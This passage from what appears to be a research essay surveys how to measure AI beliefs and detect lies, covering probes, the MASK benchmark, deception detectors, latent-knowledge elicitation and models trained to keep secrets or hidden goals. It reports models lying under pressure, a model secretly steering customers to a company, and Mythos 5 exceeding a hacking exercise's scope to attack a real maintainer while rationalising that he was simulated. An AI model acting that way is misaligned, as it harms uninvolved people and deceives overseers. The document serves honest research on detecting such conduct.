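One test is to transplant a reading from one wording to the other. Suppose that a free probe reads 0.75 when a model is told to consider whether a bridge will open "before July 1", and 0.50 for "by the end of June". In separate chats, the model advises a haulage firm to book a ferry as a precaution in 20% of runs with the first wording and 40% with the second. Let *w* be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the activations for the two wordings. While the model processes the first, replace *h*₁ with

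*h*₁ + (*w* · *h*₂ − *w* · *h*₁)*w*.

This makes the probe's reading for the first wording match its reading for the second and leaves everything orthogonal to *w* unchanged. If the model now recommends the ferry in 38% of runs, the probed direction accounts for 18 of the 20 points between the wordings, and the probe correctly detected a difference. If the figure stays at 20%, the probe was probably responding to the wording in a way that doesn't affect the advice.

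An invariant probe gives the same reading for every formulation, so there is no difference to transplant and the test needs a different version. The researcher can find a direction using one formulation, push the activations along it while the model reads each formulation, and record the model's decisions.

| Decisions that change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Those based on either formulation, by similar amounts | The model uses one shared state for both |
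| Only those based on the formulation used to find the direction | The attitude is tied to that formulation |
| None | The model doesn't use the information, or the push was too weak |
| Decisions about unrelated claims as well | The direction encodes something general, such as a tendency to agree |

The test should use decisions about something other than whether the claim is true, because otherwise it might only detect a direction that makes the model say "yes". It should also include a comparison with random directions of the same size, since a big enough push in any direction will change what a model does. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) ran into this problem with a direction that separated models trained on right answers from models trained on wrong ones. Pushes large enough to change the models'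 behaviour also made their writing less fluent, so the result was inconclusive. The direction also nearly stopped working when the questions were paraphrased.

A simpler test doesn't require intervening on the activations. An experimenter reads the probe before and after telling the model that gorse is another name for furze. Suppose the model then starts including gorse in its yellow gardens. If the probe's reading was already high and doesn't change, the probe was tracking a fact about the shrub. If the reading rises along with the change in behaviour, that is evidence that the probe was tracking what the model believed.

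Researchers should also test probes on claims that the model consistently gets wrong, in both its answers and its decisions. A good measure of belief should read "true" for a falsehood that the model relies on. Standard scoring counts that reading as an error, so the probe with the highest accuracy can be a worse measure of belief than others. Training on labels taken from the model's behaviour would avoid this problem, but such a probe might learn only to predict what the model will do, and would be of little use for finding information that the model has but does not reveal.

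## When a false statement is a lie

Someone who tells a driver that a closed bridge is open may be lying or may be mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts the standard definition, on which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to accept as true. The first condition separates lies from mistakes, and the second excludes actors and novelists, whose audiences know that the work is fiction.

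Some researchers drop the second condition for language models, because a model's intentions are even harder to establish than its beliefs. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, whatever it is trying to achieve. Such a statement can be true, as when a speaker who wrongly thinks that the bridge is closed lies to the driver by saying that it is open.

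Checking the facts can't show whether a statement is a lie, and often reading the statement can't either. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Training had given the goal to only one of them, so only that model's denial was a lie. Detecting a lie therefore requires comparing the statement with what the model believes. Unless the conversation or the model's training makes the belief clear, the tester has to ask the model for it, and the answer may depend on how the question is phrased.

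### One assertion, two credences

Suppose a model tells a haulage firm that a new bridge will open before July 1. When a tester asks in separate chats, with no pressure toward either answer, the model gives a credence of 0.90 that the bridge will open "before July 1" and 0.20 that it will open "by the end of June". The tester will record the model's statement to the firm as honest if they use only the first wording, and as a lie if they use only the second.

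If what we believe is just a set of possible worlds, the two wordings express one belief, and the model can't have two credences in it. Either a measurement is wrong or the model has no settled belief. Adding guises lets the model accept the claim under one wording and reject it under the other, but then defining a lie as saying something you believe to be false counts Pierre as lying when he sincerely says "Londres est jolie", because he also believes under an English guise that the city isn't pretty. He plainly isn't lying, so the definition must also require that the speaker believe the statement false under the guise in which they make it. By that definition, the model's statement is honest.

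Theories on which the two wordings express different beliefs don't need the clause. On these theories, the model asserted what it believed, so if the bridge opens late, the model made an honest mistake. We can still criticise its unequal credences as bad reasoning, but not as dishonesty.

On the fragmentation view, the model's belief is divided, and whether the statement is a lie depends on which fragment guided its answer to the firm. An interpretationist would look at what else the model does. If it quietly books ferries for July while telling the firm to rely on the bridge, the lower credence explains its behaviour better and the statement looks like a lie. If its decisions follow whichever wording it saw last, no single belief predicts them, and the statement is neither honest nor a lie.

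Philosophers haven't settled this, but an evaluator can't wait for them and should start by comparing the statement with the model's credence in it as worded. Accusing someone of lying means saying that they had a different answer and withheld it. A model that gives the same answer when nothing pushes it to has withheld nothing. If a contrary belief under any wording were enough, Pierre would count as a liar, and so would a mathematician who asserts a conjecture while doubting a statement that nobody has recognised as equivalent to it.

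This rule has a loophole, because a model might say and even "believe" the approved wording while basing its decisions on the other. The evaluator should therefore record the conflict separately, as neither honest nor a lie, and then show the model both wordings side by side. If the model had missed the connection, it should settle on one number and withdraw its statement if that number is low. If it agrees that the wordings match but keeps acting on 0.20 and repeats its assurance to the firm, the evaluator has good grounds for calling the assurance a lie. The firm shouldn't rely on the original statement in either case.

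### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models understand this link between assertion and belief.

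The models read that someone called Robin had sincerely made a statement, and judged whether it made sense. Overall, they accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the denial of belief ("but I don't think it is") made little difference. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment, models that reasoned before answering accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence. The models evidently distinguish asserting a claim from reciting it.

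They seem to do this without working out what the speaker believes. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations could explain what she said, and the answers often conflicted. Many models answered that Robin wouldn't utter Moore's sentence if she disbelieved something her evidence supported, but also gave the same situation as an explanation for her uttering it. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models can identify absurd sentences but don't derive the absurdity from what is required of someone who makes an assertion.

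The bridge case can be made into a harder test: "The bridge will open before July 1, but I don't believe it will open by the end of June." This is as absurd as Moore's original to anyone who sees that the two deadlines are the same. A model that relies on a remembered rule about repeated claims might accept it.

### How MASK labels a lie

MASK contains 1,500 claims, 1,000 of them public. For most of them, the procedure is:

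1. Put the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with another aim, such as writing a press statement, and record what it says about the claim.
2. Ask about the claim three times in a neutral setting. If the claim has a yes-or-no answer, ask two more questions about related details.
3. Have another model convert each reply into an answer about the claim. A hedge such as "some people say" counts as no answer.
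4. Compare the statement under pressure with the neutral answers. If the neutral answers agree with each other and the statement contradicts them, it is a lie.

Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief if its neutral answers conflict or show no knowledge. They record evasions under pressure separately, and count neither outcome as a lie. People labelled 150 examples, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

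MASK would probably classify the bridge statement as "no belief" if one of its questions happened to use the second wording, and as honest otherwise. Asking three times mostly tests whether the model repeats its answer. Only the two extra questions test anything like coherence, and MASK doesn't include them for claims about quantities.

Of the leading models Ren and colleagues tested, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of the claims, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the claims, and it lied at least once in ten attempts on 63.0% of them. When the researchers later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, its answer matched MASK's label 83.6% of the time.

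Models trained with more computation were more accurate but lied more, partly because larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Under MASK's rules, a model without a consistent belief can't lie. Llama 3.2 1B lied on only 13.1% of the claims, but this low rate isn't evidence of honesty on the claims where it had no consistent belief. Excluding the cases without a belief weakened but did not remove the link between scale and lying. The link disappeared when the researchers also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

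Some later models do much better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of 88.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and about 45% for the Code World Model. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are now well behind the frontier.

An "honesty" score can count only explicitly honest answers, or every answer that isn't a lie. Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B was explicitly honest on 24.7% of claims and lied on 44.9%, so it scores 24.7% on the first measure and 55.1% on the second. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 53.6% for the same model, which is close to the second figure. Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty raised the score to 81.2%.

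### Was it an assertion, and did the belief survive?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, identify three obstacles to labelling examples of deception and doubt that researchers can yet do it reliably. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

A misleading response may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may similarly have no beliefs about what Alice will think.

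The model may also be playing a part. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions ("I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight"), which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It is similarly unclear whether a model is lying when it continues a user's draft that already contains a falsehood. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests the commercial model Jev as a lie detector, reports 13 false alarms on MASK items of this kind. In 11 of them, MASK's judge had labeled the model as not committed to the claim.

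Finally, a prompt meant to induce a lie may change the belief instead. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They suspect that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its answers were sincere.

A tester who looks for knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception doesn't have to show intent, but still has to show what the model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that consistent answers across rephrasings are often good evidence of belief. But a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie when questioned, so the tester has to ask in some other context and assume that the model's belief is the same in both.

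Researchers disagree about which of a model's beliefs a statement must contradict to count as a lie. Cooney requires the model to hold the contrary belief in the context where it makes the statement. von Klinski and colleagues use the belief of the default assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. They choose this rule for safety, since the user hears the same falsehood whatever the character believes. That is a good reason to flag the statement, but "believed false by the assistant" would describe it better than "lie".

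### Testing deception probes

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of models instructed to be honest or deceptive. On one role-playing test, they reported that the probes caught 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney found that their code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

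Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench the same year. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, and the lies differ in motive and subject. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four of the seven Liars' Bench datasets with Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives the share of pairs in which each probe scored the lie above the honest response, where guessing would get 50%. The last two probes read the activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?"

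| What the model lies about | General probe on the response | General probe on the follow-up | Follow-up probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | 76% | 54% | 100% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 64% | 47% | 75% |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 14% | 42% | 94% |

The activations clearly contain information that separates the responses, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails to detect another. The last column may also overstate how well the best probes detect lying, because they could use any feature that distinguishes the two groups.

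Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Lies* how easily this can happen. In the last dataset, 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies are denials that it knows the answer. Checking whether a response denies knowledge ranks about 92% of pairs correctly, without using any activations. For a fairer test, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest responses, all worded "I do not know the answer."

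To find a direction that represents knowledge, they used 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed every question with the same scripted denials. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. Across the wider benchmark, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of a model's lies at a 1% false alarm rate.

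When a probe fails to flag a false statement, the failure is hard to interpret if the model never believed the statement was false. Cooney surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. He then trained new models and checked their beliefs through their reasoning and, for some, through other tasks. For example, one model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. On these new models, the two kinds of probe had median accuracies of only 52% and 65%, where guessing would get 50%.

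Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven of the same kinds of model. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and read activations from several layers and many tokens. They also tested an eighth model of their own, and the probes ranked at least 90% of pairs correctly for five of the eight. Asking "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" did about as well on average, so it is unclear whether the probes have an advantage here.

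Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model secretly steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and behaved normally with users on the free tier. It denied having this goal to both groups. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the same model can lie to business customers and sincerely tell free users the same falsehood.

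In another test, they asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and counted its answer as a belief only if all ten answers matched. This tests repeat stability but not invariance, so the model in the bridge example could pass.

### When most accusations are wrong

Even a good detector can make mostly false accusations if lies are rare. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 statements, 10 of which are lies. A detector catches 90% of the lies. It also flags 5% of the honest statements, because it asks for the belief in different words from the statement and the model's answer flips. On average it flags 9 lies and 49.5 honest statements, so the share of flags that are right is

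9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15.

Running the same test again won't help much if the flips persist, because the same pair of wordings will produce the same conflict. Asking again in the statement's own words should help more. Suppose this clears 80% of the false flags and also wrongly clears one lie. That leaves 8 correct flags and 9.9 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining flags are correct.

Using a stricter threshold instead can miss too many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsified reports by AI agents that ranked 97.9% of pairs correctly. It caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. If those rates applied to the 1,000 statements, the stricter threshold would halve the number of incorrect flags but lose two-thirds of the correct ones, so the share of flags that were correct would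 fall from about 22% to 16%.

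## Eliciting what a model knows but does not say

Latent knowledge is information that a model has and can use but doesn't report when asked. For example, a model may know that a bridge will open late but answer only that it can't discuss the schedule. This leaves the person who asked badly informed, but a lie detector can't catch it because the model has made no statement about the date to check. Latent knowledge is hard to define as well as to extract, because a model may be able to use a piece of information for one question but not for another.

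### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem with an imaginary vault, where robot arms and other machinery protect a diamond while a camera films it. An AI called the predictor predicts what the camera would show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program picks the sequence whose footage looks best to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage, the predictor must represent the trick somehow, so it has information that the people watching lack.

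The obvious remedy is to train another program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the right answers in cases they can check. But at least two very different reporters would do perfectly in those cases:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms and reads the answer off it.
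- A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the footage fools people, and then nobody can supply the right answer for training. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difference between them using Bayesian networks. The predictor and the human each have a network that connects what the camera shows to its causes. The direct translator maps the causes in the predictor's network to those in the human's. The human simulator carries over only the observations, then infers the causes as the human would. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the human simulator is one of many reporters that could fit the training answers without translating anything.

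### Penalising inconsistent answers

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that method would fail. One proposal is to ask many related questions and penalise inconsistent answers. The direct translator takes all its answers from one description of the vault, so they should agree. People contradict themselves, so a simulated person should too, and the penalty would favour the direct translator.

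The breaker's reply is that a simulated human can be consistent too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulated person puts the chance of a theft at 1%. They expect the footage to show the diamond 99.9% of the time if it is there and 2% of the time if it isn't, since few thieves would bother with a picture. After seeing the diamond on camera, their credence in a theft should be

(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0002.

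The human simulator then gives 0.9998 to "the diamond is in the vault" and 0.0002 to "the diamond is gone" and any equivalent statement. These answers are coherent, but they are badly wrong if there is a picture in front of the lens. A consistency check can't reveal the mistake because it doesn't compare the answers with what the predictor represents. Unsupervised truth probes have the same weakness, and it is why a system like Scientist AI has to fit its credences to data as well as to one another.

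The penalty could even favour a human simulator over an honest translator. The predictor is a bounded reasoner, so its information may conflict. One part of its calculation might represent a thief's van driving off with the diamond while another represents the diamond on its stand, without the predictor connecting the two. An honest translator would report both and be penalised, while a human simulator with consistent answers would not. It is safer to penalise conflicts only between answers to questions that the predictor can easily connect, such as "Is the diamond gone?" and "Is the diamond still there?"

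The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related idea, penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it should work with any predictor of that footage, whereas a translator must fit one predictor's internal language. The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a human but first tests whether its predictor works as expected.

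### Knowing the answer to one question and not another

Paul Christiano argued in a talk that eliciting a model's knowledge would be a large step towards safety even if it worked only in "straightforward" cases, where it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to explain it to a person. With language models, this is often unclear.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported what they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", 79% of the time. Given the parent, as in "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", it named the celebrity 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name.

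The models' failure to recall the composer's name from the title is less surprising given how they learn. Training on a sentence that starts with the name raises the probability of the title after the name, but doesn't directly raise the probability of the name after the title. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they did understand the relation.

A model can also answer two questions correctly but fail a question that combines them. To say where the director of *Fight Club* was born, for example, it has to identify the director and then his birthplace. Ofir Press and colleagues found in 2022 that when GPT-3 models answered both steps correctly, they still got about 40% of the combined questions wrong, and larger models did no better on this measure. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans later trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. When the models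 didn't write out their reasoning, they couldn't combine two invented facts learned separately, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with an ordinary one.

These figures come from old models and shouldn't be used as failure rates for current ones. A model that writes out its reasoning can first find Fincher and then look up his birthplace. Models are also getting better at working without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Reversal is harder to fix by reasoning, because the model has to think of Tom Cruise before it can check who his mother is. Developers can instead add reversed versions of the facts to the training text.

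Whether GPT-4 knew that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother is better answered with Elga and Rayo's table of what information is available for which purpose than with a yes or no. The information was available for a question about Cruise but often not for one about Pfeiffer. Claims about latent knowledge also need to specify a task, since "the model knows it" could mean that the model can answer some question about the fact, that it uses the fact in its decisions, or only that someone could work the fact out from its weights.

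### Withheld, not retrieved or never computed

A model may fail to give a correct answer for any of three reasons, and the elicitation method is at fault to a different degree in each case.

| | What has happened | What would produce the answer | Is the method at fault for missing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withheld** | The model has found the answer and gives another reply | Removing the reason to hide it, or reading the activations | Yes |
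| **Not retrieved** | The answer is stored, but this question doesn't bring it up | A different question or cue | Only if the method is supposed to search what the model has stored |
| **Never computed** | The answer follows from what the model has stored, but the model hasn't worked it out | More computation | No |

A model that has never tested whether 1,022,117 is prime has no latent knowledge of its factors, 1009 and 1013. A method that gets the model to divide by every prime up to the square root teaches it something new, or lets it teach itself. Counting every consequence of a model's information as latent knowledge would assume logical omniscience, and every elicitation method would fail by that standard.

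*Is ELK enough?* describes cases in the vault example where a plan contains everything needed to find out where the diamond ends up, but some reasonable predictor designs would answer "Yes, it's in the vault" wherever the diamond is. The direct translator would report that answer faithfully, so the error comes from the predictor and improving the reporter would not fix it.

Published success rates can group these cases together. *MechELK* (2026), a method that locates knowledge in a model's activations and then tries to elicit it, identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was "incorrect or evasive". An evasive model may be withholding something, while an incorrect one may have failed to retrieve the answer or never worked it out. In the remaining 21.7% of cases, the method might have failed, or the model might have had no latent knowledge to find.

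A model's refusal to help can turn out to be a retrieval failure. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. In this preliminary work, they found that signs of harm, together with a feature for refusal, reduced the model's attention to the correct option, so the parts that normally pass it on to the output didn't pick it up. Turning down that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A single intervention was therefore enough to recover most of the correct answers, but it isn't clear that the model had identified them and deliberately withheld them.

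### Models trained to err or keep a secret

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models in which they have planted hidden knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 small models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 question sets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "23 + 45 = 78" true.

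In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them might learn to detect either one. The two answers differ in Bob's prompts, and there the best probes mostly kept tracking the right answer, recovering 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

In the test that matters most for the vault, researchers train each method on easy questions with Alice and test it on hard questions with Bob, since people can label only what they can check. The best method ranked roughly 78% of pairs correctly, recovering 75% of the gap between a floor of 53% and a ceiling of 87%. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap, and only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the examples, as its inventors intended.

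Mallen and colleagues also trained a probe with the correct answers on Bob's own prompts, and it recovered 98% of the gap. Nearly all the information was therefore in the activations, and the shortfall arose because the weaker probes missed some of it. The result may slightly overstate how well the methods work, though, because the researchers altered each model only lightly and the original calculation may have survived. A model that had learned Bob's arithmetic from the start might not represent the correct answer at all.

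Secrets are a closer match for deliberate withholding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and recovered the word both by clever prompting and by reading the activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, then built a harder set of tests with three kinds of secret:

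- a word such as "gold", which the model hints at but won't say
- an instruction in code, which the model obeys but won't reveal
- the user's gender, which shapes the model's advice but which it denies knowing

For each kind, a smaller model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using one elicitation method. When the auditor's evidence came from direct questions, the best methods needed no access to activations. In one, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message, since its training in secrecy mainly concerned its own replies. Both methods let the auditor find the coded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

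Reading the activations helped less, and Cywiński and colleagues give a reason that applies to belief probes generally: a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret. The secret is in the weights, so the model can act on it elsewhere, but on many runs it never appeared in the activations during the refusal. On those runs the mistake is in the choice of question, because a better probe would find nothing either. The activations were much more informative on ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret to reply.

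Almost none of the researchers' elicitation techniques worked when they asked directly for the secret word. The techniques worked notably better when combined with asking for the word in another language, because training had suppressed the English word in particular, more than the model's knowledge of the secret.

Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on material related to the secret. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations, which made reading the activations unrealistically effective for finding the secret word. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The auditor still had the advantage of being told what kind of secret to look for. A real audit also has no answer key, and a model made to continue "My secret is:" will write something whether or not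 it has a secret.

### Turning activations into text

A probe tests only for what its designer thought to look for, but several newer methods produce open-ended descriptions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) contrasts LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations, with its own method, which trains a second persona inside the model to report on what the first is doing.

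*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. When Anthropic used the method to test Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings.

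The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, but there are two reasons to be careful about using them as evidence of belief. First, the copy of the model that writes the description can do its own reasoning. If the activations represent "43 × 37", the copy might write "1591", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original model had computed the product. Second, the copy has to choose words. If the activations would lead the model to answer differently about "four figures" and "at least 1,000", a description that uses one phrase may wrongly suggest that the model connects it with the other.

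Other tools detect single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading which concepts a model represents at its middle layers, and found that it more reliably identifies the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. A tool like this could help diagnose failures on two-step questions. If it detects "Fincher" but not his birthplace, the model stopped after the first step.

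Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards such methods because it expects a model's written reasoning to reveal less as more of the work happens internally. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving tractable, and the company already uses monitors based on it in production. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

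### A judgement that didn't guide the action

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a defined target. The model went beyond that target and tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the episode in simulation to compare the model's actions with its judgement of them.

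During a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet. From the same point, they either let the model carry on or asked it a direct question. When asked, with about four additions, it answered more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to carry on, it still continued the attack in every run with all 16 additions.

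The model may have known the attack was harmful and gone ahead anyway. A person can believe that an act will hurt a stranger and still do it without having incoherent credences.

Alternatively, the model may have formed the judgement only when asked for it. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack in Järviniemi and colleagues' tests included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have considered such harm, or may have considered it without writing it down. If it never considered the harm, the direct question prompted a new calculation instead of revealing the result of an earlier one. In the terms used above, the harm would be a consequence never computed during the task.

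When the researchers added a section that told the model outright not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it wasn't simply ignoring the summary. The facts alone had not changed its behavior, even though it could conclude from them, when asked, that it should not attack.

The elicited judgement also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether a real person would be harmed, six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said yes. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their stated judgement and their actions. These questions aren't equivalent, because an attack through an invented maintainer could still harm real people who install the software. A model that answers them differently may therefore be coherent, but the number of models found to act against their stated judgement depends on which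 question the tester asks.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each step of the task. As the task went on, it became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. It often gave poor reasons. In 90% of its responses about whether the maintainer was real, it cited the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers also have. All the invalid reasons the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They suspect motivated reasoning, but they rely on the models' own words, which they can't verify, and all their replays were simulations.

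A further experiment could help show whether the model judges that the attack would cause harm and overrides that judgement, or never makes it. The researchers could copy a run just before the attack, ask the model in one copy whether a real person would suffer, and let both copies continue, keeping the answer in the first copy's context. If the model then stopped in the copy where it was asked, it probably hadn't been considering the harm before. If it agreed that a real person would suffer but still attacked as often as in the other copy, a failure to think of the harm would no longer explain the attack.
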